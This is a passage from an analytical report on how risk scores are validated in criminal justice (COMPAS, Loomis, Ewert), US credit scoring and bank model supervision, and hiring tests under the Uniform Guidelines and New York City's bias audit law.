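| | Reoffend after a low score | Reoffend after a high score | Whole group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
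| People the tool was built on | 10% | 40% | 25% | 0.70 |
| Group A | 5% | 25% | 15% | 0.70 |
| Group B | 23% | 27% | 25% | 0.53 |

In Group A the score still separates higher-risk from lower-risk prisoners, but a prison that reads a high score as a 40% risk will keep many high scorers in stricter conditions than they need. Recalibration fixes this, because staff only have to learn that a high score means a 25% risk for this group. In Group B the average predicted risk is exactly right, but the score is almost useless for judging any one prisoner's risk. Relabelling the scores wouldn't help, so the prison should stop using them. The Court's two options, modifying how a tool is used and abandoning it, roughly match these two faults.

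By the time of the trial, no one had completed any of the analyses that could rule out cultural bias in Ewert's five tools. The judgment mentions only one study, from 2013, which suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicts reoffending among Indigenous offenders. Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. Small samples are a serious problem when the outcome is rare. If 300 men leave prison and 30 of them commit another violent offence, a measured AUC of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.59 to 0.81, so the tool could be poor or good. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge gave her evidence little weight.

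Researchers have tested other tools more closely on new populations. Minnesota now uses a Canadian tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* tested it on 131,899 assessments and found that its predictions were weak to moderate. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) quotes a 2008 study that found "inconsistent validity" across ethnic and racial groups for an older version of the Canadian tool and for COMPAS, the score used on Loomis.

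COMPAS has the longest record of results, and they vary a lot. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same prison system found that its general scale met the conventional standard, an AUC of 0.70, but its violence scale fell short. The *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, from the state's criminal justice agency, found an AUC of 0.71 among people on probation. One of the Wisconsin judges later cited that result as "71% accuracy", but an AUC is not the share of predictions that were correct. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* measured that share in Broward County, Florida, and found it was 61% for reoffending of any kind.

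ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and wrongly marked white defendants as low risk more often than Black ones. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the score has predictive parity, meaning that a high score is followed by reoffending about equally often in both groups. Both findings can be true of the same score when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) looked at Hispanic defendants, whom this debate had mostly left out, and reported a disparate impact on them too.

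A newer test, from *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), checks construct validity by comparing how well a score predicts rearrest with how well it predicts something it shouldn't be measuring. COMPAS predicted rearrest no better than it identified young defendants. The result for race was borderline, and the researchers also counted it as a failure. Their data cover only defendants who had the opportunity to reoffend, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

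### Loomis and the written warnings

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high on all three risk scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

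Loomis argued that due process gave him a right to accurate information at sentencing, and that he couldn't test COMPAS because Northpointe, its developer, kept the weights secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin answered in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as his 12 previous arrests. This is closer to verification than to validation, because Loomis could confirm the number of arrests without learning whether 12 arrests predict what Northpointe thinks they predict.

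Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of sex. The court thought a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women. The Canadian majority had used much the same reasoning about cultural differences between populations, but in Loomis it counted in the tool's favour.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. They may use it to help decide whether a person can be safely supervised in the community, but it cannot settle that question, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, since for Loomis the alternative to community supervision was prison. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

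Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions. The judge has to be told that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest the tool rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often, and that corrections staff, not sentencing judges, were its intended users. The remaining caution is about transfer: COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin. (By cross-validation the court meant external validation on the state's own population.)

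The judge who sentenced Loomis did not know of these cautions. The court upheld the sentence because he later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Justice Abrahamson said the justices did not understand the tool well either. At oral argument they repeatedly asked how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

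### Wisconsin after the warning

Wisconsin could have done its own validation study of COMPAS. Before COMPAS, the Department of Corrections used a risk form called the DOC 502 and hired outside researchers to revalidate it on a current population, as the CSG Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument* describes. The previous validation dated from 1984, so the state had been slow to update it.

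The Wisconsin Department of Corrections worked on the norms for COMPAS, which set the group against which a person's answers are ranked. A man in the top tenth of a national sample might fall only in the top third of Wisconsin's probationers. The department's draft *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* drew on 17,593 assessments from one part of the state's system and 3,546 from another, all from 2012 and 2013. It compared the groups by race but had no figure for Native Americans in COMPAS's original norm group. The department then adopted Wisconsin norms for new assessments, apparently before the court ruled. If so, the court's warning about a national sample was already out of date for some defendants when the court wrote it.

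Norming doesn't involve outcomes, so the department could rank every offender against other Wisconsin offenders without learning whether those near the top reoffend more often.

The closest thing to a later outcome study is an undergraduate thesis, Loudermilk Bhatia's *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (2024). She used state corrections data and found that people with higher COMPAS levels were more likely to return to prison, which is evidence that the score ranks Wisconsin offenders in roughly the right order. This evidence is weakened by the state's use of COMPAS to decide how closely to supervise people, since closer supervision can itself send more of them back. She found no relationship on average between risk level and sentence length. Judges may have been obeying the limits set in *Loomis*, or they may never have given the scores much weight. Eight years after the ruling, she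 was still calling for rigorous external validation.

### Research or stop, warn and proceed

A warning is easy to add and works immediately, and a judge who knows a score's weaknesses can discount it. But a judge who knows only that there is no Wisconsin study doesn't know the size or direction of the error. If told that a high score means a 25% chance of reoffending in Wisconsin rather than 40%, the judge could adjust. Without such a figure, the judge can ignore the score or use it as before, and either would be consistent with the warning. The Wisconsin court said that the cautions should change as evidence arrived, but it ordered nobody to produce that evidence, so the warning took the place of a validation study.

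The Canadian order assigns the research to the correctional service, which holds the data. It goes further than California's duty to measure, because a bad enough result may oblige the service to stop using the tools. But as the dissenters noted, nobody knows how bad the result must be. The research is also slow, because prisoners must be released and then followed for years, and the order let the service keep using the tools in the meantime. Validation studies can be too narrow as well. *Compounding Injustice* points out that they look at the effects of a single score, when a high score can lead to a longer record and so to a higher score next time.

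Stopping use of a score also has a drawback, because the decisions still have to be made. The Wisconsin justices worried that judges would act on intuition, and there is some reason for that worry. A draft report from the state's court system found Black men 28% more likely than white men to receive a prison sentence, and Hispanic men 19% more likely. *Methodology used in Wisconsin Court System study can produce biased findings* (Hanson, 2021) disputed the method. Even if the true gaps are smaller, removing a flawed score does not make the process neutral. In the Canadian case, if the service dropped the tools only for Indigenous prisoners, staff would assess them by clinical judgment, which may be more biased than the formula used for everyone else.

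This is a good argument against banning every score that lacks a local study, but a weaker one for keeping COMPAS, because intuition is not the only alternative. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. Wisconsin could publish a formula that short, and defendants could work out their own scores. The state would still need to test the formula on Wisconsin offenders, and any bias in arrest records would affect the scores.

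## Credit scores and bank models

US credit law directly addresses the problem that Ewert raised, a score built on data from other people. A lender may start using a credit score that another company built, but it must test the score on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. A score that fails the test loses a legal privilege. The rule is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation from the Federal Reserve in 2011. The Federal Reserve keeps its own version for some car dealers, with the same definition of a sound score.

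### The price of using age

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex, age and several other characteristics, but it treats age more leniently than the rest. A lender may count age in a score that qualifies as an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system". eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), the government's online text of the Federal Reserve version, lists the four criteria for that status.

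One criterion requires the developer to have compared creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants who applied within "a reasonable preceding period of time". This rules out a formula based on a loan officer's hunches or on loans made decades earlier. The regulation doesn't define "creditworthy", so the lender decides whether someone who once paid two months late counts as a bad risk. The regulation refers to applicants, but a lender only learns how the people it accepted repaid, which is the selective labels problem again. Lenders often estimate how the people they refused would have repaid, which the regulation neither requires nor forbids.

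The developer must also have built the score to judge creditworthiness in light of the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping down bad debts and operating costs. A score built to predict who will answer a marketing letter would presumably not qualify, even if it predicted defaults well.

The developer must also have used accepted statistical methods to build and validate the score. The regulation does not specify a statistic or an acceptance threshold.

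The last criterion requires the lender to revalidate the score periodically and adjust it "as necessary to maintain predictive ability", whereas California's counties only have to measure predictive ability. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the agency's official interpretation, sets no fixed interval but calls for revalidation often enough to meet professional statistical standards. It suggests that lenders calculate the delinquency rate for each band of scores or compare recent applicants with those on whom they validated the score. Comparing applicants gives an earlier warning, because a lender knows an applicant's score at once but may wait a year or more for defaults. However, a change in applicants doesn't prove that the score has stopped working.

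A lender may keep using a score that misses these criteria. Regulation B then classes the score as a "judgmental system", the same category as a loan officer's reading of an application form, even if a computer calculates it from a fixed formula. The lender may not use age as a scoring factor in such a system, but it may consider age when interpreting other facts about an applicant. Braunstein (2010), in *Credit scoring*, her testimony to Congress as head of the Federal Reserve's consumer division, gave the example of a young applicant who has only recently started work. The lender may consider the applicant's age when deciding how much a short employment record matters.

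Even a score that qualifies must not penalize applicants for old age. Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 to those aged 30 to 49, and 40 to those aged 50 to 61. Applicants aged 62 or over, whom the regulation calls elderly, must then get at least 40 points, even if the lender's records show that they default slightly more often than people in their fifties. If the records justify giving elderly applicants 45 points, the lender must give them 45.

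Braunstein told Congress that few lenders used this permission to consider age in their scores. One reason may be that they could get much the same information elsewhere. A 2007 Federal Reserve study of more than 300,000 credit records found that the length of a person's credit history partly stood in for age, although it also predicted repayment in its own right. The study also found that recent immigrants had slightly lower scores than their repayment record implied, because their short credit histories looked like those of young people, who default more often. Regulation B's criteria do not require a lender to look for this kind of error in one group if the score predicts well overall.

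The standard has mattered more than the permission to consider age. According to Braunstein, examiners and lenders used the standard as a benchmark for any credit score, whether or not the score considered age.

### A score from another lender

A lender may buy a finished scoring system, or build one from other lenders' loan records. The four criteria apply either way. If the lender cannot validate the system on its own credit experience during development, it must do so when it has "sufficient credit experience". A system that fails that test no longer qualifies "for that creditor". The same score can therefore be a statistically sound system at one bank and a judgmental system at another. (Employers who borrow validity evidence for job tests work under different rules.)

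In a hypothetical example, a national bank builds a credit score that uses age as a factor. A credit union buys the score and lends to everyone who scores 600 or more. After two years, it has 2,000 loans to check.

| Score | Default rate at the bank | Credit union's loans | Credit union's defaults | Credit union's default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 639 | 12% | 400 | 56 | 14% |
| 640 to 679 | 8% | 500 | 55 | 11% |
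| 680 to 719 | 5% | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 720 or more | 2% | 500 | 45 | 9% |

At the bank's default rates, the credit union would have expected 128 defaults, but it had 216. If the rate in every band had risen in proportion, to about 20%, 14%, 8% and 3%, the credit union could have kept the score and raised its cut-off or its interest rates.

The larger problem is that default rates differ much less between score bands at the credit union. At the bank, people in the lowest band defaulted six times as often as people in the highest, but at the credit union they defaulted only about one and a half times as often. If the credit union raised its cut-off to 640, it would turn away 400 borrowers but lower its default rate only from 10.8% to 10%. The AUC across the four bands, with the same mix of scores in both places, falls from 0.66 at the bank to 0.55 at the credit union.

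A credit union could argue that the score still passes "this validity test", because higher scores still go with fewer defaults and the gap between 14% and 9% is bigger than chance would usually produce. A statistician could reply that the score predicts default too weakly to be worth using. Neither the regulation nor the CFPB's comment gives a number that would settle the question.

If the credit union accepts that the score has failed, it has to stop counting age, which probably means asking the bank for a different version. If the score had never included age, failure would have no consequence under this rule, and the credit union could keep using it to refuse people. It would still have a financial reason to stop, since defaults cost it money. Credit has an advantage over jail here, because a county doesn't pay for most of its tool's errors. But a lender loses only a little profit on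 each good borrower it refuses.

The rule is also vague about when the test is due. The number of defaults matters more than the number of loans. With 100 loans in the top band and a true default rate of 2%, the credit union would expect two defaults but could easily see none or four. Until it has enough defaults for the test, the score keeps its status, so a small lender could count age for years based on another lender's records.

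### What the CFPB changed in 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended Regulation B in April 2026 but did not change the definition, the borrowed-system rule or the permission to use age. It removed a warning from the official commentary on credit scoring that neutral factors in a score could be challenged under the "effects test". Under that test, also called disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a policy that applies the same rules to everyone but harms a protected group more than others without a good justification. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the test.

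Evidence that a factor predicts default is a natural answer to a disparate impact claim, so the possibility of such claims gave lenders a legal reason to validate their scores. For a lender that never counts age, the amendment removes that reason under the Act. The CFPB argued that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in other discrimination laws, and that earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports instead. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the Act allows disparate impact claims. For home loans, part of the incentive to validate remains because the Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them.

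The change may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community development organisations sued in October 2026 to overturn the amendments, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second such suit, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

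### Approving a score for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Validation is a condition of use in one part of the credit market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates them. Neither company has to use credit scores. If it requires one before it will buy a loan, though, the score must come from a model that the company has approved under FHFA's rule, set out in eCFR's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019). Approval has four phases:

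1. Solicitation of applications. FHFA decides when the companies must invite new models. Each company drafts its terms, FHFA reviews them, and the company publishes them for at least 90 days before it accepts applications.
2. Submission and initial review. The developer pays a fee, shows that lenders already use the score, and certifies that the model uses no factor based directly on a protected characteristic or highly correlated solely with one.
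3. Credit Score Assessment. The company, or an independent tester that it approves, tests the model's accuracy, reliability and integrity on home loans the company has bought. This phase lasts 180 days, with up to two extensions of 30 days.
4. Enterprise Business Assessment. Within 240 days, the company tests the score again inside its own systems and weighs fair lending, costs, competition and the developer's fitness as a supplier.

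The company then proposes a decision, and FHFA has 45 days to approve or reject it, though it can take longer. The first round would have lasted about two years if every step had taken its full allotted time.

A model is accurate under this rule if it ranks borrowers correctly by their risk of not repaying. It is reliable if it stays accurate through the economic cycle. Tests must show this for at least two points in the cycle, so a model that ranked borrowers well in a boom and badly in a recession would fail this requirement. A model has integrity if it uses relevant data that reasonably cover the borrower's credit history and finances.

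FHFA's rule has an acceptance threshold, unlike Regulation B, California's pretrial law and the First Step Act. A new model must be more accurate than the models a company already uses, and at least as reliable. The rule doesn't say how much more accurate, and with millions of loans to test on, a company could detect an improvement too small for any lender to notice. In the first round, each company set its own benchmark for the accuracy test in the Credit Score Assessment, so it compared a new model's accuracy with that of current models only in the business assessment.

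The test data can also bias the comparison in either direction. The loans a company has bought don't include borrowers whom lenders turned down over their current score, so the data can't show whether a new model scores those people better. But the sample can also favour the new score. Because the current score helped decide which loans went through, it varies less among those loans, which makes it look worse at ranking borrowers. The same happens to risk scores among released defendants. The new score is less affected.

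FHFA approved two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, in October 2022. It did not open VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders that sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until September 2026, when it ended a limited rollout (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). Its target for full rollout of FICO 10T is September 2028, almost six years after approval (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The rule sets no date for retesting an approved model. Outsiders can do some checking themselves, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released historical scores from both models for about 2013 to 2025. Nunes (2026), in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*, describes these as data for model testing.

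The two companies have also unified their pricing for loans scored with VantageScore 4.0 and with the older "classic" FICO score, as Sinnock reported in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (2026). A common price requires that the same number mean the same default risk on both scores, which a test of ranking doesn't check. If 720 means a 2% chance of default on one score and 3% on the other, both can rank borrowers correctly while the shared price is wrong for one of them. And if a lender can pick the better of two scores for each borrower, the scores it submits will be too optimistic on average, for the same reason that the best of twenty falls tools looked better than it was.

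### Bank supervision after SR 11-7

Banks use models for many purposes besides credit scoring, such as valuing assets and detecting money laundering. From April 2011, the main US guidance on checking these models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter written jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

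SR 26-2 divides validation into three components. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. For a credit score, a reviewer might check whether the development sample included a recession. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, as the credit union did with its 2,000 loans. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. The bank sets its own performance thresholds and timetable. Validation generally comes before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using a model early, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

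Vendors often keep a model's code, data or method secret. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still have the model validated, by its own staff or by outsiders, and should learn what it can about the design and the development data. Secrecy mostly hampers the review of conceptual soundness, because a bank with the scores and repayment records can do the outcomes analysis without seeing the formula. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections could likewise have tested COMPAS without its weights. SR 26-2 doesn't call for a bank to refuse a vendor that discloses too little, whereas California bars its pretrial agencies from choosing a tool whose scoring they cannot publish.

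SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the agencies keep their power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank for skipping a validation that the guidance recommends, but could act if the bank made unsound loans because nobody had checked the model. The agencies decide where the line between those two cases falls.

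The new guidance is also less demanding than the old. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds that the agencies cut the detailed passages on checking computer code and on override analysis, the review of cases where staff overruled a model. They also put less weight on separating model validators from model builders. SR 11-7 was meant mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, while SR 26-2 is meant mainly for those with more than $30 billion. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

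There was a case for loosening the guidance. Orrick notes that examiners and banks had applied the old version more rigidly than regulators intended, especially at community banks, and the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that it did not require those banks to validate models every year. A small bank with a few simple models gains little from yearly paperwork. The drawback is that a bank's decision not to validate now has no direct consequence, and outsiders may not learn about it until the bank has losses.

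### Generative AI outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agencies say they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models, including machine-learning credit scores, remain covered. Banks are to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

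American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for withdrawing a framework without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors its AI, and that banks will have to answer without knowing what would satisfy them. It also warns that when one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, a mistake can spread through a whole business process with nobody clearly responsible for it, whereas SR 11-7 dealt with individual models that each had a named owner.

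The main defence of the new guidance, given in the same piece, is that SR 11-7 suited statistical models with predictable behaviour, and that applying it rigidly to language models created legal uncertainty that slowed careful adoption. The American Bankers Association, the industry's lobby group, welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

The defence is strongest on outcomes analysis. A credit score predicts whether a borrower will repay, and within a few years the bank knows whether they did. A language model that summarises loan files makes no prediction that a later event could confirm, so the bank would need people to grade the summaries against its own standard. But the critic seems right that this is a reason to adapt the method, and that the general ideas in SR 26-2, such as stating a model's purpose, testing it before use and monitoring it afterwards, would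 apply to a language model without much change.

The exclusion can also apply to only part of a loan decision. If a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and passes an income figure to a credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. SR 26-2 treats checking the quality of a model's inputs as part of testing, so a careful bank would still catch bad income figures. But a less careful bank could validate the scoring model on clean historical data and never test the language model that now supplies those figures.

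Regulation B has no such exclusion. A language model that scored applicants directly could consider age only if it met the same four criteria as any other score. A lender that obtained the model elsewhere could start using it without repayment records of its own, but would have to validate it on its own borrowers once it had enough of them.

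## Hiring tests

An employer that fails to validate a hiring test may be breaking the law, but only if the test screens out one group much more than another. A lender, by contrast, gains permission to count age by validating its credit score. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers some requirements that look neutral. The company had required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

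Seven years later, four federal agencies jointly issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which set out how an employer can show such a relation. The guidelines, published in the Code of Federal Regulations, are one of the most detailed official accounts of validation. In 2026 the federal government began to withdraw them.

### When an employer has to validate

The Guidelines cover anything an employer uses to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, from written tests to casual interviews, so they cover software that ranks CVs. They call for a validity study only if the procedure has an "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group. Using such a procedure counts as discrimination unless the employer validates it, removes the impact or has another justification under federal law.

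Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an AI tool screens 800 applicants for an employer:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 200 |
| Passed the screen | 240 | 56 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |

Dividing 28 by 40 gives 70%, which is below the 80% threshold. To reach it, the tool would have had to pass 64 Black applicants, or 32%.

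The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. If an employer hires 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 75%, but hiring one more woman would close the gap, so the agencies may disregard the difference. If a large employer passes 50% of 2,000 men and 42% of 2,000 women, the ratio is 84%, which is above the 80% threshold. But chance would almost never produce a gap that large among so many people, so it may still count as adverse impact if it also matters in practice.

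The agencies usually look at the whole hiring process before its parts. If the employer in the table goes on to hire 30 white and 10 Black applicants, 5% of each group, the agencies would not ordinarily expect it to validate the screening tool. But this is only an enforcement policy, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence when a single step screens out one group without good reason.

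A tool that passed applicants at random would rarely trigger these requirements. The Guidelines encourage employers to use valid procedures anyway, but an employer can use an invalid test for years if it rejects every group at about the same rate.

### What each kind of study must show

A criterion study has to show that people with higher scores do better at important parts of the job. The employer compares scores with production rates, error rates, absences, length of service or supervisors' ratings. Ratings need particular care because supervisors may be biased or already know the scores. The Guidelines generally accept a relationship that is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, meaning a useless test would produce a result that strong at most one time in twenty.

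That is an acceptance threshold, but a weak one, because it depends on the size of the study as well as the quality of the test. With 50 workers, the correlation between scores and performance has to reach about 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 5,000 workers, 0.03 is enough, and a test that weak is barely better than choosing at random. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation and rely on judgment instead. A test with a low correlation, a large study behind it and a large adverse impact is subject to "close review".

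They also warn against measuring a test's validity on the same workers whose data were used to set its weights, an easy mistake to make with machine learning. Employers can guard against this by using a large sample or checking the test on different workers. The selective labels problem affects these studies too, since an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Researchers may correct for the narrower range of scores among the people hired, but they must also report the uncorrected figure.

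A content study has to show that the test is a representative sample of the job, and it needs no performance data. A software company could use one to justify a coding exercise for programmers. An employer cannot rely mainly on content evidence for a test of intelligence, personality, judgment or leadership, or for skills that people learn on the job. Software that scores recorded interviews for "leadership" would need a different kind of evidence.

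A construct study suits such traits. It has to show that the test measures the trait and that the trait matters for important work. The Guidelines describe this as an "extensive and arduous effort" and normally call for a criterion study to support the link to work, so the seller of the interview software would still need performance data.

The evidence must also fit the way the employer uses the test. A study that supports a pass mark may not support ranking applicants if ranking has a greater adverse impact. As part of the study, the employer should look for alternatives that are about equally valid and exclude fewer people from the affected group. The Guidelines set no date for repeating a study and leave the employer to judge whether the job or the labour market has changed enough to make it outdated.

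If a test has an adverse impact, the employer generally also has to investigate whether it is fair, provided there are enough workers in each group. Suppose women average 60 points and men 70 on a test for warehouse jobs, but both go on to pack 100 boxes an hour. The test is unfair under the Guidelines because the difference in scores doesn't reflect a difference in performance. If the women packed fewer boxes, in line with their lower scores, the test would be fair in this sense but would have the same adverse impact.

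This resembles the calibration check that revealed the PSA's errors in Sacramento, and it has the same weakness. If supervisors underrate women, a test that also underrates them will look fair, just as biased arrest records can make a risk score look accurate. The Guidelines therefore tell employers to examine the performance measure itself for bias.

An employer that finds unfairness may revise the test, replace it or change how it uses the scores, so that each group's chance of selection matches its chance of doing the job well. In 1991 Congress banned the most direct method, which is to adjust scores or cut-offs by race or sex.

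### An AI tool sold to many employers

Few employers have enough staff in one job to run a criterion study, so most would have to rely on someone else's. The Guidelines allow this on four conditions:

1. The study clearly shows that the test is valid.
2. Workers in the two jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours, as job analyses of both jobs show.
3. The study examined fairness for each group that makes up a significant part of the borrowing employer's labour market.
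4. No other difference is likely to affect validity significantly.

Suppose a vendor has tested its AI screening tool on 1,200 call-centre agents at three insurance companies and found that the tool's scores had a correlation of 0.25 with the share of calls the agents resolved. A bank hiring call-centre agents could probably rely on the study once it had analysed its own jobs. A hospital screening ward receptionists probably could not, because although receptionists also answer the phone, much of their work is face to face.

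A call centre in Texas where half the applicants are Hispanic might fail the fairness condition if only 40 of the 1,200 agents were Hispanic. If the call centre was too small to study fairness itself, it could still use the tool until it became able to do so or studies elsewhere found the tool unfair. This exception is generous to small employers, but the applicants about whom least is known may go without a fairness study for longest.

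Regulation B requires a lender that uses another company's credit score to test it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. An employer that meets the four conditions doesn't have to do this later, so it could use the tool for years without comparing scores with how its own recruits perform. But the employer has to do more at the start, because a lender can adopt another company's score without showing that its borrowers are similar to that company's.

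AI tools create difficulties that the drafters did not have to consider. If a vendor replaces its model every few months, the validation study describes a version no longer in use. If it trains a separate model for each customer, there may be no common tool to study. Many tools also learn from past hiring decisions, and accurately predicting whom recruiters chose does not show that a model can predict who will do the job well. However, a vendor can pool data from many customers. The Guidelines encourage such cooperative studies, and data from fifty employers could answer questions that one employer's data could not.

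The employer remains responsible even if a vendor built the tool. Before buying, it should make sure the vendor will hand over its validity evidence if an agency asks. Under the Guidelines, the employer also cannot replace evidence of validity with promotional literature, testimonials, the seller's credentials, the name of the test, or data on how many other companies use it.

### New York City's bias audits

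New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor groups candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together, then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

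For the 800 applicants in the earlier example, the audit would report a ratio of 0.70 for Black applicants. The employer could publish the figure and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio. Under the Guidelines, an employer with the same ratio would have to show that the tool relates to the job.

The city's audit doesn't measure whether the tool predicts job performance, so an applicant can't tell from the summary whether the test is useful. A program that picked candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1.0 for every large group, while a well-validated test with a ratio of 0.70 would look much worse.

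The city's law is stricter in two respects. The employer must commission the audit even if no one suspects a disparity, and it must publish the result, whereas under the Guidelines employers need only keep records for inspection. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' data for the audit.

### The Justice Department's opinion

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability, the doctrine that *Griggs* established. In February 2026 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department whether the commission's approach was constitutional. On 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines violate both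 Title VII and the Constitution.

Its constitutional argument is that the Guidelines pressure employers to do what the government could not do itself, and that some will respond by balancing their hiring by race. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer under the Guidelines has to track results by race and either pay for a study or change the results. The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better, rather than face a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII.

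The office therefore reads disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intentional discrimination. The plaintiff has to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. The employer only has to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumed to be job-related, and only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" can lead to liability.

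On that reading, the Guidelines require far more than the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items that the Guidelines mark "essential" in reporting a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It argues that most employers cannot understand these requirements, and that the cost of meeting them pushes employers towards hiring by race.

The complaint about cost is fair, though the Guidelines excuse small employers from most fairness studies and simplify their record-keeping. The office's reading of the statute is harder to accept. Title VII requires a challenged practice to be "job related for the position in question", which suggests that an employer needs evidence about that position, and a general presumption in favour of aptitude tests doesn't provide it. The office relies heavily on a 2015 decision about housing and a 2026 decision about voting rights.

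It also presumes that high-school requirements are job-related, although the Supreme Court rejected such a requirement in *Griggs*. The office replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no discriminatory intent.

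If courts adopted the office's view, the employer with the AI screening tool might need only a plausible explanation of why the tool relates to the job, without having to compare its scores with anyone's job performance.

### Withdrawing the Guidelines

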